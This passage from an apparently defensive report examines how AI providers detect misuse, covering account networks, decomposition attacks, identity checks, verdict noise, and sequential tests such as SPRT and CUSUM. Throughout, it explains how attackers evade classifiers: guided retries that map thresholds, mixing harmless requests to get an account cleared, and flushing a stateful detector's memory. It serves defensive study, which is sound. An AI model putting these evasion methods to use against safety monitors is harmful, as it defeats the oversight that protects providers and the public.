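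Those companies wanted large numbers of ordinary answers, but an attacker could use the same kind of network to retry forbidden requests. If the provider closed each account after ten flags, 5,380 accounts would allow 53,800 flagged attempts. At *m* = 0.1%, about 54 more attempts would get through unflagged.

Banning accounts one at a time does little against a network with spare accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them together. In the February cases, it had linked accounts by their network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata. The figures in both reports come from Anthropic, which is describing its competitors' conduct, and they exclude any network it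 failed to link.

### What a provider can do without linkage

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a provider can achieve when nothing shows that an attacker's accounts are connected. It studies harmful tasks that require several answers, each acceptable on its own. The provider sees every request and its history, but not who ends up with the answers.

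Three accounts that each ask one question may belong to one attacker or to three unrelated users. If the requests look the same in both cases, the provider has to treat them the same, however accurately its classifier assesses them. To stop the attacker, the provider must refuse at least one of the questions, and it will then refuse that question to unrelated users too.

The researchers calculated the best possible result for a defender with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each answer contributes to a task. They first assumed that the attacker plans every request in advance and makes only one attempt at each, and that his requests are indistinguishable from honest ones. The attacker's chance of success is then:

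attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*, or zero if *B* is larger than *D*

Here *B* is the average number of harmless requests the defender refuses, and *D* is the smallest number the defender must refuse to stop every attack. *D* is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of harmless equivalents of the question in each task that has the fewest.

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that AI models refuse when asked for the whole task at once. They matched the individual questions with 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. *D* was 1,998, so stopping every attack would require refusing 17.5% of these harmless requests. If at most 1% could be refused, the formula gives the attacker a 94% chance of success.

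The defender does much better if honest users ask such questions from established accounts while the attacker uses new ones. By refusing new accounts, it can then stop every attack while refusing only about 0.8% of the matched harmless requests. This no longer works when the attacker can retry. Under the 1% cap, attack success rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

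The reason is that honest newcomers retry as well. To withstand sixteen attempts, the defender must also refuse an honest newcomer sixteen times, which uses up the allowance much faster. This result depends on counting every refusal. If the provider instead counts each honest user's task once, and only if every attempt at it fails, the researchers' formula gives the same trade-off for any number of retries. That may be a fairer measure of the harm, since sixteen refusals of one question are hardly sixteen times as bad as one.

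Tests of actual detectors avoid this difficulty because their thresholds stayed fixed as the attacker gained attempts. Sun and colleagues compared ten policies, including one with no defence and one that knew exactly what each request contributed. A policy could refuse at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On tasks similar to those used for tuning, the best practical detector within both caps let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On new kinds of tasks, with many harmless requests for the same functions, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% within two.

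The detectors did better when fewer honest users asked similar questions. With one harmless equivalent for each of the attacker's requests, one detector held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% within five attempts. In another test that favoured the detector, it stopped every attack limited to a single attempt, but 99% succeeded when the attacker could retry once. In a separate simulation, attackers who also adapted to the verdicts reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to a fixed approach.

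All the tasks were synthetic, and there are no public records of how real attackers combine answers from different accounts. The results are also not evidence against linking accounts through payment records or verified identities, which the model excludes by design. For comparison, a policy given information on which answers would end up with the same person stopped every attack without refusing any harmless requests.

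### Linking accounts by what they ask

Accounts that share no address or payment card may still ask about the same things. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor that summarises the topics of each account's questions every week. It looks for a group of accounts whose topics have moved in the same direction, and raises an alarm if that group stands out more than nearly all the groups it found in previous weeks.

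Khilar tested the monitor on real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each network address as one account. He added 50 simulated accounts that each sent about 33 questions a week to collect training data, for a total of about 1,640. After settling the design, he ran the monitor on 17 later weeks of previously unused data. When the questions came from a standard mathematics dataset, different versions of the monitor caught the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost nothing.

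Honest users also act together. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company may test a model from several accounts. In Khilar's earlier tests, ten honest accounts running a mathematics benchmark set off the alarm about as often as a real campaign. Suppose that an honest group indistinguishable from a campaign appears in one week in five, and that the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. A monitor that uses only the questions could then catch at most 5% of such campaigns, because it would flag the honest group at the same rate, and 5% of one week in five is 1% of weeks.

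The good results also depended on the campaign's size relative to the service. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. Campaigns that escaped every detector lost at least 58% of the benefit of a detectable one, but he measured this with one small model and one benchmark. He did not test networks that pass on real customers' requests, as in the Moonshot case, and these may be impossible to distinguish from their customers.

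The monitor looks more useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts once the provider has linked some of them. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole network. That test used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the results and assumed the provider knew the campaign's size, so a real service would probably do worse. Still, a provider that had connected a few accounts through a shared payment card could use those accounts' questions to look for others.

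### Making new identities harder to get

Stricter rules for SIM cards appear to raise the price of a fake account. A verification in Japan costs about 19 times as much as one in the United States. But a provider that accepts numbers from anywhere benefits little from Japan's rules, since an attacker can buy a number elsewhere. Such rules also affect everyone who needs a phone, including people with good reasons not to register their names.

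Checking identity documents can limit an attacker more directly, because he needs a different person's documents for each account. It also excludes people who have no suitable documents, and requires others to trust the provider with theirs. Anthropic can require a check when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it does not serve, and bans accounts that fail. Suppose a service has a million honest newcomers and 3% of them cannot or will not show a document. If it checks everyone, it loses 30,000 of them. If it checks only the 2% who look suspicious, and the same share of them show no document, it loses 600. But an attacker can then use an account until it looks suspicious.

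Even a universal check at registration would leave gaps, because somebody other than the person who opened an account may be using it later. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese seller that advertises TikTok accounts already verified under a real name. Attackers also hijack real customers' accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks.

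A service could also take a refundable deposit for each new account. If the deposit were $20, a network of 24,000 accounts would have to deposit $480,000 and would lose the money for any accounts the provider closed. An honest customer would pay once and get the money back after a few months. As with deposits on single requests, stolen cards would weaken the deterrent and some people could not afford to pay. Low request limits for new accounts require no deposit, but they would not have stopped the Moonshot network, which needed only about six requests a day from each account.

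Sun and colleagues also mention credentials that protect privacy. An organisation checks someone's identity once and issues a cryptographic token, which the person can use to prove to a service that they passed the check without revealing who they are. If each person can get only one token per service, the service can count attempts per person without knowing anyone's name. But people without identity documents would still be excluded, and some holders might sell or lend their tokens.

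Linkage without identity checks also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep and compare data about all its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Khilar warns that monitoring everyone's questions together can leak information about individual users, and recommends human review before a provider acts on an alarm.

Providers can reserve the most intrusive checks for the most dangerous uses. After investigating several cases of biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons, Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. It would need information about their accounts and institutions, and would have to keep some data to detect misuse. Most customers would never face these checks, but a legitimate researcher without a well-known employer might find them hard to pass.

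## What each verdict tells the attacker

An attacker with few accounts can still get through if he learns from each attempt. The retry formula describes *blind* retries, which ignore earlier verdicts. In *guided* retries, the attacker uses those verdicts to choose his next request. This roughly doubled attackers' success rate in the simulation by Sun and colleagues.

### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a bank flags every transfer above a secret limit, which may be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. A thief who searched for the exact limit blindly might have to try all 1,000 amounts, but he can use each verdict to choose the next amount, starting in the middle. If $500 passes, the limit is at least $500, and if the bank flags it, the limit is lower. Each answer halves the remaining range. Ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so ten answers are enough, and 20 would be enough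 for a million possible limits.

Passwords give a guesser much less help. A wrong password rules out only itself, and the login page doesn't reveal how close it was.

About half of the thief's ten answers will be flags, so penalties for flags affect how he can search. If he is allowed only one flag, he has to work upwards from the bottom, which can take 999 attempts. He needs at most 45 attempts with two flags, 19 with three and 11 with five. A penalty for flags therefore prevents this kind of learning only if it is very strict.

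Real detectors are much harder to map. A classifier that screens AI requests responds to many features of a text, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. A change that gets his request past the detector may also make the answer useless. If the provider retrains the detector, the verdicts he has already collected may no longer apply.

A strong detector's verdicts also contain less information. A yes-or-no answer is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. If a detector flags 999 of every 1,000 attempts, an attacker learns almost nothing from one more flag. Measured by entropy, about 88 verdicts from this detector contain as much information as one answer with equally likely outcomes.

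### How many verdicts are enough

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many verdicts an attacker needs to get past a detector without mapping all of it. Their attacker has an ideal message, such as the most persuasive sales pitch, and every departure from it costs him something:

cost of a message = sum over all features of (price of changing the feature × size of the change)

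The attacker wants to find the message that best serves his purpose among those the detector allows. Lowd and Meek call a type of detector learnable if the number of verdicts he needs to do this is at most a polynomial in the number of features, such as its square. If the number of verdicts doubled with each extra feature, the search would soon become impractical.

Many spam filters are linear, which means that they add up a weight for each feature and flag the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features are quantities, an attacker can get as close as he likes to the message that evades the filter with the least change, in effect by searching for a cut-off separately for each feature. When the features are words that are either present or absent, even finding out whether a particular word matters can be practically impossible. But if all changes count equally, he can still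 find a message that evades the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

Other detectors are hard to evade in a few attempts. If a detector allows only two messages and the attacker knows one of them, he can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message.

Lowd and Meek tested the theory on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer sent messages to a test account and saw only which ones the filter blocked. Depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could change, the median run took between 9,000 and 261,000 messages, and the longest took about 6.5 million. At one message a minute, the lowest median would take about six days and the highest about six months.

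More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes. A longer word list reduced the number of changes needed but slowed the search. Against one filter, a list of 23,000 words led to a median of 23 changes after 261,000 messages, compared with 34 changes after 25,000 messages for a list of the 1,000 most common words.

These figures leave out the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the spammer found no word that affected the verdict. On the other hand, Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam could greatly reduce the number of messages needed. The filters also stayed the same during the tests, and Lowd and Meek left open how well the method would work against a noisy or frequently retrained filter.

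*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result to detectors whose flagged or allowed requests form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The attacker again needs only a polynomial number of verdicts, and he doesn't have to reconstruct the region's boundary, which can be very hard to do. A longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), explicitly assumes that the detector does not adapt during the attack.

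If a provider can train a detector efficiently, an attacker can also copy it efficiently, as Vorobeychik and Li showed in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014). The provider trains on requests labelled harmless or malicious, while the attacker trains on requests labelled with the detector's verdicts. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because the detector itself is a rule that fits his labels perfectly. But his copy is reliable only for the kinds of requests on which he has collected verdicts.

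### Yes-or-no answers from malware detectors

An attacker can guide his retries even when the detector hides its score. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) tested two detectors of malicious PDF files that returned only accept or reject. The simulated attacker had 500 malicious files and a program that altered them at random, and he could check privately whether an altered file still did harm. He used the number of random changes needed to flip a verdict as a rough substitute for the missing score.

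All 500 files eventually got past both detectors, even with blind search. The guided search needed up to 450 times fewer verdicts than the simplest blind search, but most of this saving came from the private checks. A better blind search, which used those checks to decide which files to submit, needed up to 94 times fewer verdicts than the simplest one. Against the detector PDFRATE, the better blind search took about 1,000 verdicts per file, and guidance typically reduced this by a factor of two to four.

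Guidance made a bigger difference when the researchers set stricter thresholds and limited each file to 2,500 verdicts. The table shows the share of files that got through, including results for an older method guided by the detector's scores.

| Detector and threshold | Blind search | Guided by scores | Guided by yes-or-no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFRATE, slightly stricter | 91% | 100% | 100% |
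| PDFRATE, much stricter | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost, stricter | 8% | 50% | 62% |

At the strict thresholds, the guided search succeeded seven to eight times as often as the blind one. A provider that tests a strict detector only against blind retries could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

The stricter thresholds may have caused honest users little trouble in this case. PDFRATE's developers had reported that large changes to its threshold hardly affected accuracy, because most ordinary files score close to one extreme or the other. An AI-request classifier may not have this advantage, since a toxicologist's questions can score close to a poisoner's.

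### Withholding scores and reasons

A score can still help an attacker a great deal. A score with 1,000 levels can contain about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. In Dang and colleagues' test, the method guided by yes-or-no verdicts did better than the score-based one, but it also made more use of the private checks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) says that attacks that use scores generally need fewer attempts and succeed more often.

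Without a score, honest customers can't tell a borderline decision from a clear one, and some services have to provide scores because their customers rely on them. For these services, Javeri and colleagues propose altering the scores slightly to steer an attacker in the wrong direction. Their method never changes the top label, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who looks only at the labels. It also gives honest customers slightly inaccurate scores.

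A refusal that names which of eight rules the request broke can also give the attacker as much information as three more yes-or-no answers. But a toxicologist who gets no reason can't tell whether to rephrase the question, give up or appeal, and an appeal is difficult without knowing what to dispute. Naming a broad rule, such as the one on chemical weapons, gives honest users most of what they need without revealing which words raised the score. A human reviewer can discuss the details with people who appeal.

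Providers can also help some honest users without explaining the detector to everyone. Anthropic uses a probe to check all Claude Opus 5 traffic for hacking requests and a second classifier to examine whatever the probe flags. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme that lifts some of the blocks. They have to identify themselves, but they don't need to work out what triggered a refusal.

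### Delaying the penalty

A provider can refuse a request at once but wait before closing the account, or it can let the request through and act later. If it acts a week later, after hundreds of requests, the attacker may not know which of them led to his detection.

In the bank example, suppose all transfers appear to succeed and the bank closes the offending accounts once a week. The thief's ten answers now take ten weeks instead of a few minutes. He could avoid the wait by testing all the amounts in the same week from 999 accounts, but he would lose about half of them, which at $5 each would cost him about $2,500. If he could wait two weeks, about 60 accounts would be enough. Delay therefore works best when accounts are expensive.

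Closing accounts in batches also helps against networks of accounts, because the provider can identify more of them before the attacker notices and moves to new ones. But the abuse continues in the meantime. Waiting a week may be acceptable with spam, where each message does little harm, but not with a request for help making a chemical weapon, where one answer could be enough. The delay also hurts honest users whose accounts are closed by mistake, because they may no longer remember what they did, and a batch of wrongful closures produces many appeals at once.

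### Answering with a weaker model

Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 can end a conversation or pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a service doesn't announce the switch, an attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the classifier flagged the request. The attacker therefore learns each verdict more slowly and with less certainty.

The weaker fallback model may still help the attacker. Anthropic tested how often its models could write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 would therefore leave the attacker with a small part of Opus 5's ability, unless Opus 4.8 or another safeguard refuses the request.

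Opus 4.8 is also somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse. In an automated audit of about 1,000 scenarios, Opus 5 with its fallback did slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, including help with prohibited hacking. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm.

For an honest user, a weaker answer is often better than none. But a programmer who doesn't know the service has switched to a weaker answer may trust it too much, and he can't appeal a decision he doesn't know about. If the service announces the switch, he can appeal, but attackers again get a clear verdict.

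### Adding noise

Random noise in the verdicts makes it harder to learn from them, but it also lets some forbidden requests through. Suppose the bank reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. The thief's ten answers are then all correct only 35% of the time. If he asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, he has a 92% chance of finding the limit, but he needs 50 attempts instead of ten. A thief who only wants one transfer above the limit to go through can keep resending it, and has a 41% chance of success within five attempts, compared with no chance if there were no noise.

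Research on image classifiers supports both sides. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight attacks that learn from a model's answers and report that adding a little noise to each picture disrupts most attacks of this kind with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) that the protection depends on how large the noise is compared with the changes the attacker makes between attempts. Lucas and colleagues, who warn of the nag factor, also accept that randomness hinders attackers who have to learn from answers.

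Noise therefore hinders an attacker who is still searching for a request that works, but helps one who already has a request worth resending. Even the searching attacker can average out the noise if attempts take little effort. Averaging 100 noisy scores reduces the typical error to a tenth, so noise multiplies the number of attempts he needs but doesn't stop him.

A provider can stop identical retries from succeeding by luck if it calculates the noise from the request itself. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against people who copy a classifier using its answers, does this, so the same input always gets the same response. The drawback is that an input that gets a wrong response gets it every time, so an honest user gains nothing by trying again.

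Fixed noise stops only exact repeats, because the bank calculates new noise if the thief changes the transfer by even one cent. The bank could ignore cents when it calculates the noise, but the thief could then change the amount by a dollar.

Noise is safer when it works in only one direction. If the bank sometimes flags transfers below the limit but never allows one above it, the thief can no longer trust every flag, and no forbidden transfer passes by luck. However, honest customers get more false alarms. Dang and colleagues suggest randomising only the verdicts on files that score close to the threshold, where there are few ordinary files, but they did not test this.

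Switching at random between two detectors makes them harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li calculated how often the attacker's best copy would then disagree with the service:

error of the copy = *d* × the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*

Here *d* is the share of requests on which the two detectors disagree, and *p* is the chance of using the first one. If they disagree on 4% of requests and the provider uses them equally often, the copy is wrong 2% of the time. But two detectors that each make errors on 1% of requests can disagree on at most 2%, so the copy would be wrong at most 1% of the time. The provider therefore gains little by switching between good detectors. In Vorobeychik and Li's models, using both detectors equally often was best against targeted attacks, while using only the more accurate one was usually best against indiscriminate attacks.

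### Detectors that attackers can run themselves

None of these measures helps if the attacker can run the detector on his own computer, as he can with an antivirus program or a published classifier. He then faces no rate limits, flags or bans, and each attempt takes only some computing. The provider may see nothing until he submits a request that he already knows will pass.

A copy trained on collected verdicts gives the attacker some of the same freedom. Dang and colleagues mention earlier work in which inputs that fooled such a copy also fooled the original, though this depends on how closely the two agree. A provider may have good reasons to publish a detector, such as letting researchers look for its faults, but it should then assume that attackers have unlimited attempts against it and rely on additional checks that run only on its own servers.

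## Alarms that add up evidence over many attempts

When an attacker has to send his attempts to the provider, nearly every failure leaves a record. At *m* = 0.5%, he needs 200 attempts on average for one success, and the detector flags about 199 of them. An honest customer who sends 200 requests at a false alarm rate of 0.05% gets 0.1 flags on average. If the provider knows the requests come from one account, it can use the attacker's retries as evidence against him.

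An alarm that evaluates each verdict separately wastes this evidence. In the earlier AI-service example, only about 2% of flags were real attacks, so a reviewer who saw the attacker's flags one at a time would give the 199th the same 2% chance of being real as the first. Together, the flags leave almost no doubt that the customer is an attacker. If false flags are independent of each other, an honest customer has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of getting even five in 200 requests.

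### Counting flags

A *stateful* detector uses earlier requests as well as the current one. The simplest kind counts each account's flags and raises an alarm when the count reaches the flag allowance, *s*.

Suppose an honest customer sends 2,000 requests a month. At *f* = 0.05%, one false flag a month is the average, but some customers will get none and others several. If the flags are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution:

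chance of exactly *k* flags = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

Here λ, the average number of flags, is 1. The chance of no flags is 37%, so an allowance of *s* = 1 would set off the alarm for the other 63% of these customers every month. The table compares this with larger allowances. Its last column gives the chance that an attacker who sends only attempts, at *m* = 0.5%, gets one through before the alarm.

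| Flags allowed per month (*s*) | Honest customers who set off the alarm in a month | Attacker succeeds before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | one in 9 million | 4.9% |

Raising the allowance from one flag to five spares almost all honest customers, and the attacker still has a 97.5% chance of failing on each account.

These results depend on resetting the count each month. Without the reset, the average customer's count would reach 12 false flags in a year, and 99% of customers would reach five. With it, about 4% reach five in at least one month of the year.

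The number of flags that triggers an alarm also has to grow with use. A customer who sends 20,000 requests a month gets ten false flags on average, and 97% of such customers would reach five. Setting the alarm at 20 flags would trigger it for only about 0.3% of them. That is twice the larger customer's average, whereas the smaller customer needed five times the average, because larger counts vary less relative to their average. But an attacker with the larger account can also collect 19 flags without triggering an alarm.

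### When false flags come in clusters

The figures for honest customers are too optimistic, because false flags often share a cause. A customer's software may automatically resend any request that the service refuses. If it resends the request four times, one false flag becomes five. If customers still average one flag a month, a burst of five arrives once every five months. Each month, 18% of customers would then use up an allowance of five flags, instead of 0.4%.

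The provider can avoid this by counting identical requests only once. Herley and Schechter recommend the same for login pages, where a badly configured program may keep submitting an old stored password. Counting repeats once is safe only if the detector always gives the same verdict on the same request. With a randomised detector, the provider would have to count every repetition.

Some customers also ask about sensitive subjects every day. Suppose 1% of customers are toxicologists and similar specialists, and the classifier flags 2.5% of their requests. If it flags 0.025% of everyone else's, the overall false alarm rate is still about 0.05%. Each specialist then gets about 50 flags a month, so practically all of them set off the alarm whether the allowance is five flags or ten. By the Poisson calculation, raising the allowance from five to ten should reduce wrongful alarms from 0.4% of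 customers to almost none. In this example the share stays at about 1%, and the same people set off the alarm every month.

A provider should therefore measure how many honest accounts reach each allowance rather than calculate it from *f*. Instead of closing accounts automatically, it could also send these alarms to a reviewer, who may see from the account's history that the customer is a toxicologist.

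### A test that stops when it has seen enough

A plain count ignores the allowed requests between the flags. Five flags in a row are far more suspicious than five flags among 2,000 requests, but both use up the same amount of the allowance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which uses both flagged and allowed requests as evidence. He published it for general use in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). Manufacturers used it to check the quality of goods.

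The test compares two explanations of an account's behaviour, for instance that it belongs to an attacker or to an honest user. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every verdict:

new ratio = old ratio × P(verdict | attacker) / P(verdict | honest user)

A flag raises the ratio, because attackers get more flags, and an allowed request lowers it. The test ends when the ratio reaches one of two boundaries:

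upper boundary = share of attackers to catch / share of honest users to accuse

lower boundary = share of attackers to miss / share of honest users to clear

The test raises an alarm at the upper boundary, clears the account at the lower one, and continues collecting evidence between them. To catch 99% of attackers and flag at most about 1% of honest users, the provider sets the boundaries at 99 and about 0.01.

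The upper boundary limits false accusations because an attacker is at least 99 times as likely as an honest user to produce any sequence of verdicts that ends there. The chance of accusing an honest user is therefore at most 1/99 of the chance of catching an attacker, so it can't exceed about 1.01%, however long the test runs.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof assumes that the tester knows how often each kind of account produces each verdict. A provider rarely knows this about attackers, who can change their behaviour.

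### Port scans

The classic use of the test in computer security is against port scans, in which an attacker tries to connect to many addresses on a network to find vulnerable machines. Jung, Paxson and colleagues noticed in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004) that the attacker doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of the connections fail. Legitimate users usually know which address they want, so their connections fail less often.

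The researchers assumed that honest visitors connect successfully 80% of the time and scanners 20%. A failed connection therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a successful one divides it by 4. With an upper boundary of 99, four failures in a row trigger an alarm, because they raise the ratio from 1 to 256. If a visitor fails twice, succeeds once and then fails three times, the ratio goes to 4, 16, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so the alarm comes after six connections. Four successes in a row clear the visitor. Only a visitor's first connection to each address counts.

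They tested this on a day's records from each of two research laboratories and compared it with Bro and Snort, two programs that watch networks for intrusions. Bro, as the laboratories had set it up, raised an alarm after a source tried 20 different addresses, though for some common services it counted only failed attempts. Snort raised an alarm after five addresses within 60 seconds. The table shows the results for the larger laboratory, which had about 6,000 computers.

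| Detector | Known scanners caught (of 121) | Addresses they reached first, on average | Probable scanners caught (of 692) | Honest visitors accused (of 2,811) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 121 | 4.0 | 659 | 30 |
| Bro | 121 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Snort | 63 | 16.8 | 28 | 57 |

The sequential test caught known scanners after they had tried about a fifth as many addresses as Bro needed to detect them. Early detection mattered because the laboratory blocked the scanners that Bro found. When the blocking failed, attackers usually broke into a computer within hours, compared with days or weeks when it worked. Snort missed many slow scanners because its rule doesn't catch anyone who tries fewer than five addresses a minute. The sequential test has no time window, so scanners can't escape it just by waiting between attempts.

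Two of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The known scanners are the ones Bro had already found, so Bro was bound to catch all of them. Jung and colleagues labelled other visitors as probable scanners if at least 80% of their attempts to reach different addresses had failed, which is nearly the same evidence that the test uses. The researchers admit that this reasoning is almost circular, though the probable scanners did resemble known malicious visitors in other respects.

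Almost all of the 30 honest visitors flagged were web crawlers, which search engines use to find pages, or proxies, which send many people's traffic through one address. Jung and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence against such visitors or lifting their blocks after a while. Honest visitors' failures can also share a cause in the network itself. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, found that the test flags more honest visitors on networks where services often come and go. Their correction removed 29% of the false alarms in one dataset and 77% in another.

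A more sensitive alarm can also produce more work than the defender can handle. With worms and similar traffic included, the test flagged nearly 14,000 visitors in one day at the larger laboratory, while Bro's scan detector found 122. The laboratory could not block thousands of addresses a day, so it would have had to choose which scanners to block.

Attackers can manipulate the test as well. A scanner that already knows some working addresses can mix successful connections with the failures and keep the ratio between the boundaries indefinitely. Mell and Harang say in *Limitations to Threshold Random Walk Scan Detection and Mitigating Enhancements* that an attacker who knows about the test can evade it completely, and they propose improvements. An attacker can also fake the sender's address to get an innocent visitor blocked. The laboratory kept a list of important visitors' addresses that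 it never blocked.

### The same test on an AI service

Attackers on an AI service can easily mix attempts with harmless requests, so the test should not assume that an abusive account sends only attacks. Suppose the provider looks for accounts with 5% of their requests flagged by the classifier, compared with 0.05% for honest customers. Each flag then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100, and each allowed request lowers it by about 5%.

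A boundary of 99 would be far too low here, because a single flag is enough to exceed it. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, an account with a ratio of 99 has only about a 1% chance of being abusive. The provider could set the test so that it raises an alarm on only one honest account in a million, which raises the upper boundary to 990,000. An account that reaches that boundary has a 99% chance of being abusive.

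In one example, the first flag raises an account's ratio from 1 to 100. The classifier then allows 20 requests, and the ratio falls to 36. A second flag raises it to about 3,600. If the classifier also allows 20 requests after each of the second and third flags, the ratio reaches about 131,000 at the third flag and 4.7 million at the fourth, which triggers the alarm after 64 requests. An honest account needs 91 allowed requests in a row for the test to clear it, or 182 if it starts with a false flag.

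But an attacker could send 91 harmless requests to get his account cleared before attacking. If the test never cleared anyone and kept running, a long harmless history would protect him even better. After 10,000 allowed requests, it would take more than 100 flags in a row to bring the ratio back to 1.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this problem by not letting credit build up. It works with points, which are logarithms of the ratio's multipliers, and never lets the score fall below zero:

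new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for the latest verdict)

In this example, a flag adds 91 points and an allowed request subtracts one. The alarm goes off at a ratio of 990,000, which corresponds to 272 points. Three flags in a row bring an attacker to 273 points and set off the alarm, however many harmless requests he sent before them.

If false flags are independent, only about one in 50,000 honest customers with 2,000 requests a month would set off this alarm in a given month. The plain allowance of five flags caught well over 100 times as many. The chart also works better for large customers. A customer who sends 1,000 requests a minute gets 720 false flags a day, but these are on average 2,000 requests apart, so the score usually returns to zero between them. This customer would set off a false alarm about once every two months. Clusters of false flags are still a problem.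 If the provider counted repeats, software that resends a refused request twice would trigger the alarm at once.

Schechter, Jung and Berger faced the same difficulty in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (2004) with computers that behave normally until a worm, a self-spreading program, infects them. They ran the sequential test in reverse, so that earlier harmless activity would not delay the alarm. They also limited how fast a computer could make new connections, because a worm can do a lot of damage before any test has enough evidence.

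### Looking for related requests

Some attacks on classifiers involve thousands of small variations on one input, so a stateful detector can look for similar requests even if none of them is suspicious by itself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner described an early version in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which aimed to stop people from altering a picture until an image classifier mislabelled it. Eykholt and colleagues tested monitors of this kind in 2024.

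Their detector uses a neural network to reduce each picture to 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. It then finds the 50 earlier pictures from the same account that are most similar to the new one, and raises an alarm if they are too close to it on average. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would cause an alarm. Each alarm closes the account, so the number of alarms is the number of accounts an attack uses up.

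Existing attacks set off hundreds or thousands of alarms for each picture. The researchers then designed attacks to evade their own detector by disguising the similarity between pictures. The best one succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms on average. The number of alarms depended heavily on how well the detector compared pictures. The same attack set off only 12 against a cruder detector that compared them pixel by pixel.

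Chen and colleagues also estimated what it would take to avoid all 97 alarms with a single account. They assumed, in the attacker's favor, that he could foresee each one. If the detector keeps pictures for 100 hours, he can wait for the old ones to expire before each alarm, but the attack would then take more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 pictures, he can replace them with 10,000 harmless ones before each alarm. At Google's prices of the time, this would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 for the attack without a detector. Storing 10,000 pictures in their reduced form would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per customer per month.

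An attacker would choose these methods only if new accounts were expensive. At $5 each, 97 accounts cost $485, a third of the price of flushing the memory. If each account needs only a US phone verification at 26 cents, all 97 cost about $25.

The estimates also cover only one collection of small pictures and attacks from 2019. A real customer may upload hundreds of photographs of the same product, which would cause more false alarms than pictures in random order. The detector doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any mistake. The classifier mislabelled 8% of ordinary pictures, so someone who wanted one mislabelled picture could expect to find it after submitting about 13 unrelated pictures.

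Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that such detectors cannot catch every related query without also raising false alarms. In their simplest model, the detector gives each picture a fingerprint and flags any picture whose fingerprint it has seen before. Honest pictures should all have different fingerprints, and the attacker's variations should share one. The proof gives an upper limit:

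share of related queries caught ≤ 1 − *q* × (1 − *f*)

Here *q* is the chance that a variation is large enough to change the fingerprint of a typical picture. If *q* is 40% and the false alarm rate *f* is 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 60% of the variations. Increasing *f* to 10% raises this limit only to 64%. In this model, the size of the attacker's variations matters much more than the false alarm rate. A second proof covers detectors that measure similarity on a continuous scale.

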